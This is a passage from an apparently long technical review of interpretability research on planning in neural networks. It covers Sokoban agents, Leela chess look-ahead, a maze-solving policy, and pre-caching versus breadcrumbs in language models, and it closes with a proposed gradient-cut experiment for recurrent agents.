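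This interpretation has a problem if the ResNet uses 3 × 3 kernels, as the DRC does. The activations at a square after the first block would then depend only on the board within two squares of it, so they couldn't contain a route that takes distant walls and targets into account. A vector added this early may only make the short path look walled up, as the "never" vectors may do in the DRC.

In later blocks, steering the agent's path worked better than steering box routes, which fits the order in which the two parts of the map form. But Bush and colleagues report no Cutoff tests for the ResNet, so there is no evidence that changing a later step in its map alters an earlier push. Their results for this agent, which they call preliminary, make it plausible that a feed-forward agent can plan in Sokoban, but the evidence is much weaker than for the DRC.

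### Mini PacMan

A map of routes suits Sokoban because nothing moves unless the player moves it. In Mini PacMan, ghosts chase the agent as it walks through a maze eating food. Power pills make the ghosts flee for a while, during which the agent can eat the ghosts for extra reward. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent for 250 million transitions on randomly generated 13 × 13 mazes.

The researchers first tried the Sokoban label for the agent's steps and found little evidence that the network represented it. After some experimentation, they found that probes on a single square could predict whether the agent would visit it within the next 16 steps. Probes on a 3 × 3 patch were much better at also predicting the direction of each step. The researchers aren't sure whether the network stores directions across neighbouring squares or only the squares the agent will visit.

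The decoded paths often lead to a power pill or a ghost the agent can eat, and large parts of them change as the game goes on. Bush and colleagues think the agent plans as far as its current target, however many steps away it is. If so, a fixed limit of 16 steps would match the plan only roughly, which could explain why the probe scores were fairly low.

This is weak evidence for a plan because the researchers chose the label after another had failed and did not report any interventions. A list of squares the agent will soon visit is also very close to a successor representation cut off after 16 steps.

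### A chess network that looks ahead

In chess, the evidence comes from a much larger network, which is part of the engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine combines this network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied only the policy network, which gives a probability to each legal move. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The version they studied takes only the current position as input, so it has no memory either.

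This network isn't model-free in quite the same sense as the DRC, because it was trained to imitate a planner by predicting the moves that a tree search preferred. Finding look-ahead inside it is less surprising than finding a plan in an agent that learned only from reward. But the network still had to develop its own way of reproducing the search's choices in a single pass.

#### Choosing the puzzles

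Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning first move. They discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve them. They also discarded those that Leela itself got wrong, because they had no reason to expect its activations to contain the correct continuation. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

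Each player's turn counts as one move. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third move, so the network has to look beyond the opponent's reply to evaluate the knight sacrifice correctly. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% of the original set. The results therefore mostly concern sacrifices and exchanges, and they were weaker in the other puzzles.

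#### Changing the squares of future moves

To find which squares matter, the researchers made a slightly altered copy of each board, for example with one piece added or removed. They chose alterations that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they used *activation patching*, running Leela on the original board while replacing one square's activations, one layer at a time, with those from the altered board.

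They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the correct first move. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the squares where the first and third moves end, the most important square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

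So the network's first move depends strongly on what it has stored about the square of a later move. This could still be a learned pattern. A network might recognise that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach h4, without representing the rook's move as coming after the capture.

The attention heads provide more specific evidence. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information between positions, which here are the squares of the board. One head in layer 12 often moves information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting only that connection to zero, out of the head's 4,096, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting all the others to zero together had a much smaller effect.

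Other heads connect squares the way particular pieces move. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move to h4, the rook heads could compute what a rook on h4 would attack. The researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's destination square through the heads for the piece that would move there. In 60% of the puzzles tested, this lowered the log odds of the first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to use the consequences of a later move when it chooses the first, which is close to evaluation in Bush and colleagues' sense.

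Given the square of the first move, a probe could also identify the square where the third move would end, with up to 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of Leela. However, the 92% was measured only on difficult puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear best line, and accuracy could be much lower in ordinary positions.

#### How far the network looks, and whether it compares moves

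Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth because the opponent's replies count too. The probe was less accurate for moves further ahead. Its accuracy for the seventh move was low, but still better than on an untrained network.

How much a later move mattered depended on the pattern of captures. The effect was strong when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved elsewhere. It was weak when the player captured on the square the opponent had just moved to. The head in layer 12 responded to the same patterns whether they occurred at the start of the line or several moves later, which suggests that the network has a general mechanism it can reuse at different depths.

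Cruz also selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the square of one move's follow-up often made the other first move more likely. The two moves share nearly all the probability, so weakening one almost has to strengthen the other. The result therefore shows that the network's preference for a first move depends on that move's own follow-up. A network that compared moves by their consequences would behave this way, and the DRC studies found no evidence as direct. But Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A stored pattern that covers both the first move and its follow-up would produce the same effect.

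#### Solutions that the network finds and doesn't play

Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output layers to the activations of earlier layers, which shows what the network would play if it stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output was wrong. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved, using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues.

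The network still showed signs of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move, and probes could read the later moves. But 87.3% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers bias the network toward safe play. When they changed the activations to counteract this bias, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

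In these puzzles, the network represents a good continuation, which makes it more likely to play the first move, but other learned preferences outweigh this effect. An observer who read only the middle layers would predict the wrong move. This could also limit a predictor of an agent's actions, because the agent may not follow even a perfectly decoded plan.

### A maze network that represents its goal

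*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent closer in design to IMPALA. It is a feed-forward network with the same arrangement of 15 convolutional layers, but it learned by a different actor-critic method. It was trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

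About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels mark where the cheese is. To test whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. At the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, this changed the network's most likely action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

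They could also redirect the agent by setting just one of the network's 32,768 activations at that stage to a large positive value. The agent then often went towards the corresponding part of the maze instead of the real cheese. The method didn't work for every location, and moving the cheese itself worked better. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

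These channels predict the agent's route and can change it, but they don't contain the route. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares, and the walls and the goal are enough to work out every move. Similarly, changing the destination in a navigation system changes the route, even though the destination doesn't include the turns.

The replacement test supports this reading. Two mazes with the cheese in the same place usually have different walls and need different routes. If the 11 channels stored a route, copying them between such mazes should often have sent the network the wrong way. Copying them changed the network's choice in only 11% of cases, so the channels seem to contain mostly the goal's location. In the DRC, by contrast, a mark for a later step can change the agent's route.

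The rest of the maze network might still compute a route from the goal and the walls. Mini and colleagues did not look for such a route, but they found a sign that the network doesn't choose its goal by comparing routes. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict whether the network would go there, even after they accounted for the number of steps. If an agent compared routes, its choice should depend on the number of steps, since cheese just behind a wall may be many steps away.

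### What this implies for IMPALA

The studies differ in what they read from each agent and in how well they show that the agent uses it:

| Agent | Architecture | Content read | Evidence of use | Evidence of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3), Sokoban | Recurrent, three ticks | Routes of boxes and player | Strong: steering, clearing the memory and tracing weights | Partial: drops blocked routes, but no sign of scoring whole plans |
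| DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1), Sokoban | Recurrent, nine ticks or one | Routes of boxes and player | Steering in shortcut levels | Weak: maps improve with time |
| ResNet, Sokoban | Feed-forward, 24 blocks | Routes of boxes and player | Steering, but hard to interpret in the first block | A few examples of revised routes |
| DRC(3,3), Mini PacMan | Recurrent, three ticks | Squares visited within 16 steps | None reported | A few examples of changing paths |
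| Leela, chess | Feed-forward transformer that learned from search | Later moves in the best line | Strong: patching and blocked attention heads | Moderate: later moves affect the choice of the first |
| Maze network | Feed-forward, IMPALA's arrangement | Location of the goal | Replaced and edited activations | None |
| IMPALA, Sokoban | Feed-forward, 15 convolutional layers | Nothing specific, though its last convolutional layer helps a predictor | None reported | None reported |

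None of these studies examined the IMPALA agent that Chung and colleagues trained. Chung's team compared how well different parts of the agent's hidden state helped their predictor, but they did not test what those parts represent, nor did they change them to see how the agent would react. So there is no direct evidence about whether this agent stores routes, goals or only a description of the board.

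The two networks most similar to IMPALA suggest different answers. The ResNet plays the same game and was trained with the same algorithm, and it seems to represent routes. But it has 48 convolutions in its blocks, about three times as many convolutional layers as IMPALA, and had ten times as much training. The maze network has almost the same design as IMPALA, and researchers have found only goals in it. But in its game, the goal and walls are enough to determine the route, and nobody has probed the network for routes.

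The choice of layer could matter too. In the ResNet, the map was easiest to read in the middle of the network, but Chung and colleagues gave their predictor the output of IMPALA's last convolutional layer. If IMPALA forms a map, much of it may be lost by that layer. Adding the outputs of earlier blocks did not noticeably improve action prediction, which is some evidence that those blocks don't hold a better map, though the predictor may have been unable to read one.

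The amount of training is probably the best clue. Chung and colleagues stopped training soon after the point where a similar feed-forward network, tested by Guez and colleagues, still solved few levels. An agent at that stage probably has few complete routes to store, but it may already have useful features for boxes, walls and nearby targets. The easier-features explanation is therefore still more likely for IMPALA, mainly because the agent had learned so little. Its feed-forward design is probably a smaller reason, since the ResNet suggests that a feed-forward agent with more layers and more training can represent routes.

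## Can training reveal whether information was stored for later use?

Most of the tests so far examine a trained network. Another approach is to find out which part of the training caused the network to store the information. Researchers have tried this with language models, whose hidden states raise much the same question as an agent's.

A language model predicts a text one token at a time. In training, its *loss* at each position is high if it gave the true next token a low probability. The tokens after that one don't affect this loss. Even so, Pal, Sun and colleagues found in *Future Lens* (2023) that the hidden state at a single position allows probes to predict tokens further ahead, at least to some extent. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations:

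- **Pre-caching:** the model computes information now because it will help with later tokens, even if it is useless for the present one.
- **Breadcrumbs:** the model computes what helps with the present token, and the same information happens to help with later ones.

Pre-caching resembles the plan explanation for agents, and breadcrumbs resemble the easier-features explanation. But Chung and colleagues' explanations concern what the hidden states contain, while those of Wu and colleagues concern why training put it there. The two distinctions can come apart:

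| | Helps with the present output | Helps only with later outputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan** | "Accountant", when it makes the model write "an" | The route for a second box, if it doesn't affect the current move |
| **Not a plan** | The topic of a text | A partial result in a long multiplication |

Tests on training can show which column a feature belongs to, but not which row.

### Myopic training

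A transformer uses the same weights at every position, and its attention heads let each position read the hidden states of earlier ones. The loss at a later position therefore depends on what the model computed earlier. Training changes the weights along the gradient, the direction in which the total loss changes fastest. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as used at position *i*, and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position *j*, the gradient is

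$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j.$$

The terms with *j* = *i* train the computation at a position to help predict its own next token. The terms with *j* > *i* train it to help predict later tokens, and only these encourage pre-caching. Wu and colleagues left out the *j* > *i* terms, a method they call *myopic training*. A myopic model can still read its earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts those states to make them more useful later. The *myopia gap* is how much higher its loss is than an ordinary model's.

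They first tried this on a task designed to require pre-caching. At each position *n*, the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 0 or 1, and has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n.$$

If the switch is off, the answer is the current number. If it is on, the answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers x. The current number's sine never affects the current answer, but a small transformer does much better if it computes each sine when the number arrives and stores it to add up later. Otherwise, it has to compute ten sines at once.

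When the switch was on 30% of the time, an ordinary two-layer transformer reached a loss of 0.003, and probes could read the sine of the current number after the first layer. The myopic version only got its loss down to 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. The ordinary model stored sines even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the stored values were never useful.

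Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and measured their loss on new text:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Two results favour the breadcrumbs explanation. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier tokens, although it was never trained to make its hidden states useful for later ones. In another test, a new network was trained to predict only the next token from the ordinary model's stored hidden states. Its loss was 3.26, so the ordinary model seems to sacrifice almost no next-token performance for the sake of later tokens.

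Pre-caching seemed to matter more in larger models. In the Pythia family, the myopia gap grew with size from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. However, Wu and colleagues started with models that had already gone through ordinary training, then trained them further in either the ordinary or the myopic way. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how hard it is for a model to stop relying on features it has already learned to pre-cache. The training texts were also only 64 tokens long, which left little room to prepare far ahead.

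A multiplication experiment more closely resembles the DRC's thinking steps. Wu and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to a length of either five or ten. The extra zeros contain no information, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. On pairs of five-digit numbers, the longer padding raised the ordinary network's accuracy to 99% but lowered the myopic network's from 39% to 5%. The ordinary network apparently learned to use the extra positions for computation that would be useful later. The myopic network's training did not reward this, and the researchers suggest that the longer input also made it harder for attention to find the relevant digits.

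### Dividing the gradient into three parts

Myopic training compares whole models, so it doesn't show why a particular feature developed. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) introduces a method that does. The paper also identifies another way a model can acquire features that don't help with the next token, which it calls *circuit sharing*. Because the model uses the same weights at every position, a feature learned at positions where it is useful can also appear where it is useless.

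Suppose we want to know why a feature developed in $r_i^k$, the hidden state at position *i* after layer *k*. Let $L_j$ be the loss at position *j*, and let $L_j^{\text{sg}}$ be the same loss with a *stop-gradient* at $r_i^k$. A stop-gradient leaves all the numbers in the network unchanged but prevents the gradient from passing through that hidden state. The gradient of the total loss then splits into three parts:

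$$\begin{aligned}
\text{direct} &= \nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}} \\
\text{pre-cached} &= \sum_{j > i} \left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\right) \\
\text{shared} &= \sum_j \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}
\end{aligned}$$

The direct part of the gradient comes from the hidden state's effect on the next token, and the pre-cached part comes from its effect on later tokens. The shared part doesn't pass through this hidden state, but it changes the weights that compute the state. The three parts add up to the full gradient because the blocked terms cancel.

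To find out how much each part contributed to a feature, Rofin and colleagues trained a model and then a linear probe *w* that reads the feature from it. They repeated the training run with the same starting weights and the same order of data. At every step, they measured how far the probe's reading was from its final value,

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w \cdot r_\theta - w \cdot r_{\theta^*}\right)^2,$$

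where θ are the current weights and θ* the final ones. The influence of a part *G* of the gradient is $\nabla_\theta R \cdot G$. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a positive influence means that this part brought the feature closer to its final form. Adding up the influences over the whole run gives each part's total contribution.

#### Two toy tasks

In one test, a two-layer transformer sees ten letters, each chosen at random from three options. It then has to continue with a letter that most often followed "A" among those ten. It can do this by marking every letter that comes directly after an "A" and looking up the marked ones later. The marks don't help it predict any of the first ten letters, since those are random.

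Ordinary models got the first letter of the continuation right 99% of the time, and myopic models 76%. Both kinds of model solved a simpler version that needs no marks, where the model only has to continue with the most frequent letter. So pre-caching matters when the model has to prepare an intermediate result in advance.

Rofin and colleagues also trained models with separate weights for the two halves of the sequence, so that the halves could not share circuits. In both tasks, probe scores for the useless features were lowest when training allowed neither pre-caching nor sharing. Restoring either one improved the scores.

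#### Othello

In Othello, two players place pieces on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's pieces. Earlier researchers had found that a transformer trained only to predict legal moves from a list of previous moves represents the board in its hidden states. But not every piece affects which moves are legal next. Rofin and colleagues called a square useful if flipping the piece on it would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the influence of each part of the gradient:

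| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The network learns the useless squares mainly through sharing and partly through pre-caching. It represents them less well than the useful ones, and the difference grows in deeper layers. These results come from a single training run, and the researchers measured influence only for the 16 central squares.

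In this case, the network stores a description of the present board. Some of that description is there because it will help with later moves, but it contains no future moves, so it isn't a plan. If researchers showed that the DRC stores something for later use, they would still have to find out whether it was a route or a fact about the present board.

Weight sharing could also matter in the DRC, which applies the same weights to every square, at every tick and on every move. For example, Bush and colleagues found that their agent still represented box routes after they removed the player from the board. Routes are useless on such a board, but the agent computes them with weights it learned on boards with a player.

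#### Language

Rofin and colleagues also trained very small language models on simple children's stories. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for the ordinary ones. This gap is much larger than GPT-2's, although the models were far smaller, so the gap does not depend on size alone. One reason may be that the two teams cut the gradient at different points. Wu and colleagues still trained the weights that a later position uses to read an earlier hidden state. Rofin and colleagues blocked the gradient after those weights, so a model could not use later losses to learn what to read.

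Grammatical features, such as parts of speech, were about as easy to read from the myopic models as from the ordinary ones, and their direct influence was much larger than their pre-cached influence. By contrast, a feature for how far the story had progressed depended more on pre-caching in the middle layers.

Retraining a large model would cost too much, so for Gemma 2, a model with about two billion parameters, the researchers used an approximation. They removed one feature at a time at position *i* and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

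$$Q = \frac{\text{total change in the predictions of later tokens}}{\text{change in the prediction of the next token}}.$$

A high *Q* suggests that a feature is mostly pre-cached, and a low *Q* that it is mostly direct. The researchers then trained linear maps to predict tokens further ahead from the hidden state, and checked which of the 14,565 features these maps relied on. The correlation between a feature's *Q* and how much the maps relied on it was negative at every distance tested, up to five tokens ahead. If pre-caching explained why hidden states predict later tokens, the maps should have relied mostly on features with a high *Q*.

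Rofin and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about what simple predictors use, and a reason for caution in treating successful prediction as a sign of planning. It is weaker evidence that the model doesn't plan, because the maps were linear, the features came from one layer, and *Q* describes only the finished model, not how it developed. Many features with the highest *Q* concern the structure of computer code. Such a feature might represent that a bracket is still open, which affects many later tokens without showing what any particular one will be.

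A plan could also have a low *Q*. If a model represents "accountant" and therefore writes "an", the plan has a strong effect on the next token. This test would count it as mostly direct, although it is what Hanna and Ameisen mean by a plan.

### Evidence of planning in language models

Hanna and Ameisen tested their definition of planning on Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, using 458 descriptions of professions and objects, similar to the accountant example. The correct article was "an" in 105 cases. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got over 80% of the "an" cases right. Among the models in between, accuracy on these cases was higher in larger models.

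Smaller models could often predict the later word but did not choose earlier words to fit it. In a similar task about counting animals, they calculated that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that express part of each layer's computation as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found features for the planned word that were active before the models wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made models less likely to write "an" in cases they had previously gotten right. Multiplying them by five made models much more likely to write "an" in cases they had gotten wrong, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. Boosting random features didn't help. Neither change to the planned-word features had much effect when the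 correct article was "a", probably because models default to the more common article.

The feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker than when those could change, so the planned word acts largely through other features that select the article.

The models didn't show this ability on every similar task. When they had to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", they had few planning features, and changing those features had little effect.

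#### Rhymes

Planning further ahead was rare. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first line of a rhyming couplet and let them write the second. The largest model found a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers changed this model's rhyme features at the end of the first line, it ended the second line with the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so it carries the rhyme forward and uses it later.

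To test whether the model had written the rest of the line to lead up to the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the original and altered second lines and steered the model towards the new rhyme again. The model produced that rhyme about equally often after either line, so there was little sign of backward planning. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did find such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they changed the rhyme the model was going to use, the model also changed the words leading up to it.

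#### A plan that probes suggested but interventions did not confirm

Hanna and Ameisen also tested a case in which a probe seemed to find a plan. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. The probe, a small neural network, could often predict from a model's hidden state at the end of the prompt which of the four most common animals the model would choose. For Llama-3 8B, the probe's macro F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7 in nearly every layer.

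They then replaced the activations at the end of one prompt, in all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If these activations determined the choice, the model should have introduced the other prompt's animal. It did so less than 10% of the time in every model tested, and in more than 70% of cases the animal didn't change.

The models may still have had a plan. They could still read the original story at earlier positions, and may have used it to choose the same animal again. But the information the probe found evidently had little influence on the choice. The sentences also showed little sign of preparation. In one example, the words before "fox" were "a small, curious", which would suit many other animals.

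#### Horizon and unused branches

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues looked for signs of planning by compressing the hidden states into a small number of codes and measuring the mutual information between the codes for the prompt and those for each later output. This method does not require training probes on chosen labels.

The prompt's hidden states carried information further ahead in some tasks than in others. When the model had to continue sentences in an artificial grammar, the mutual information dropped to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. When it had to find a path through a graph, the mutual information remained high for later steps. On short paths with two intermediate nodes, the hidden states contained more information about the second node than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, or that there is less uncertainty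 about the second node.

Each graph had two correct paths and one incorrect path, which shared no intermediate nodes. The researchers compared how much information the hidden states contained about the correct path the model didn't take with how much they contained about the incorrect one. For models with ordinary training, the ratio was 7.60 on short paths but only 1.45 on longer ones, which the models also solved less often.

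A model that compares paths before choosing one would produce this result, but so might a model that only represents which nodes have useful connections, because both correct paths consist of such nodes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that mutual information does not directly measure planning, and they did not change the information about the unused path to test whether the model's choice depended on it.

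### How task and scale may explain the differences

The results conflict less than they seem to. In ordinary text, information that helps with the next token usually helps with later ones too, so a model can do well without computing much specifically for later tokens. Multiplication and finding a path through a graph require intermediate results that may be useless for the next token, so we should expect more pre-caching in these tasks. The experiments on synthetic data and multiplication fit this expectation.

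Model size probably matters as well. Most evidence for breadcrumbs comes from models with fewer than three billion parameters, and Qwen-3 models of that size could not yet plan for "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so a model may acquire it only after it has used up simpler ways of reducing its loss. This comparison is rough because the studies used different model families and measured different things. Hanna and Ameisen also probed a Qwen-3 model with 32 billion parameters, but they intervened only on models with up to 14 billion.

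The kind of training may also matter. A language model usually learns from texts that people wrote. If it wrongly predicts "a", the training text still continues with "an", so the mistake doesn't affect what comes next. But an agent that pushes a box into a corner has to continue from the ruined position. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs may therefore be under more pressure to plan. If so, weak planning in small language models is not a good reason to doubt the evidence for planning in the DRC.

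### Applying the test to a recurrent agent

One could use the same method to find out whether a recurrent agent stores information for later use. The DRC experiment described below is only a proposal.

The DRC's memory connects each step to the next, so in ordinary training the gradient from a later step can change what the agent stores now. Let $L_t$ be the combined loss of the actor and the critic at step *t*. The gradient splits into the same three parts as in a language model, with time steps in place of text positions. For example, the pre-cached part for the hidden state $h_t$ is

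$$\sum_{u > t}\left(\nabla L_u - \nabla L_u^{\text{sg}}\right),$$

where the stop-gradient is at $h_t$. To remove this part for every step, one would train the agent with

$$h_t = \phi(\text{sg}(h_{t-1}), S_t).$$

If the gradient were cut between steps, the agent would still receive its memory and learn how to read it, but no later loss could change what it had stored. The gradient would still pass through the three ticks within each step. One would train several agents with this cut and several without it, then train new probes on each.

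Cutting the gradient would affect an agent differently from a language model. A myopic language model is trained only to predict the next token, but an agent's update for a single action already depends on the return, which includes rewards many steps later. In the Cutoff levels, for instance, the agent has to push a box aside now because it will need the corridor later. Even with the gradient cut, training would favour agents that work out the route before making that push. Such an agent might form a new map at every step to choose its current move, and the map would stay in its memory as a breadcrumb while still being a plan.

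If the map survived the cut, this would show that the agent can learn it from its usefulness for the current decision alone, but it would not be evidence against planning. If the map became much worse, some of it had probably developed because it helped later.

The long-term path channels would be the most informative to examine, because the delayed pushes they hold often seem irrelevant to the current move. If the cut removed these pushes but left the next few moves intact, this would be good evidence that the DRC stores parts of its plan for later use. Probing should also cover ordinary facts, such as which boxes are stuck. If those became equally hard to read, the cut might just have produced a worse agent.

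For the same reason, one should compare agents that solve about the same share of levels and probe them on the same boards. The agents with the cut would probably need more training to solve that share.

Another useful measure would be how much the agent benefits from thinking steps. If it learned to use them as the ordinary network used the extra zeros in multiplication, the cut should reduce the benefit. Some benefit might remain because the weights are shared. Training would still teach them to extend routes over the three ticks of a single move, and they might keep doing so while the agent stood still.

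To rule out sharing, one could start every training level with waiting steps, give the network separate weights for those steps, and ignore the loss during the wait. Gradients would still have to flow between steps, because the separate weights could learn only from losses after the wait. Any routes those weights learned to build would have developed because they helped later.

Measuring the influence of each part of the gradient, as Rofin and colleagues did, would be harder. Their method requires repeating a training run exactly. But an agent generates its own training data, and IMPALA collects that data from many copies of the agent running at slightly different speeds, so researchers would have to record all the data and the order in which the learner used it.

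#### Why a feed-forward agent offers no such path

The IMPALA agent of Chung and colleagues has no memory, so what it computes now can affect later steps only through the action it takes, which changes the board. Actor-critic training treats the resulting boards as given and sends no gradient back through the game. For every later step, a stop-gradient at $h_t$ would therefore make no difference, and

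$$\nabla L_u - \nabla L_u^{\text{sg}} = 0.$$

The pre-cached part of the gradient is always zero, so cutting it would change nothing. Later rewards still affect training through the return, which enters the direct gradient for the current action and value.

A feed-forward agent could still learn to work out a route because the route helps it choose its current move. Sharing could then make the same route appear on boards where the agent doesn't need it. But a useful description of the board would develop through the same two parts of the gradient, so for IMPALA the gradient test can't help decide between the plan and easier-features explanations.
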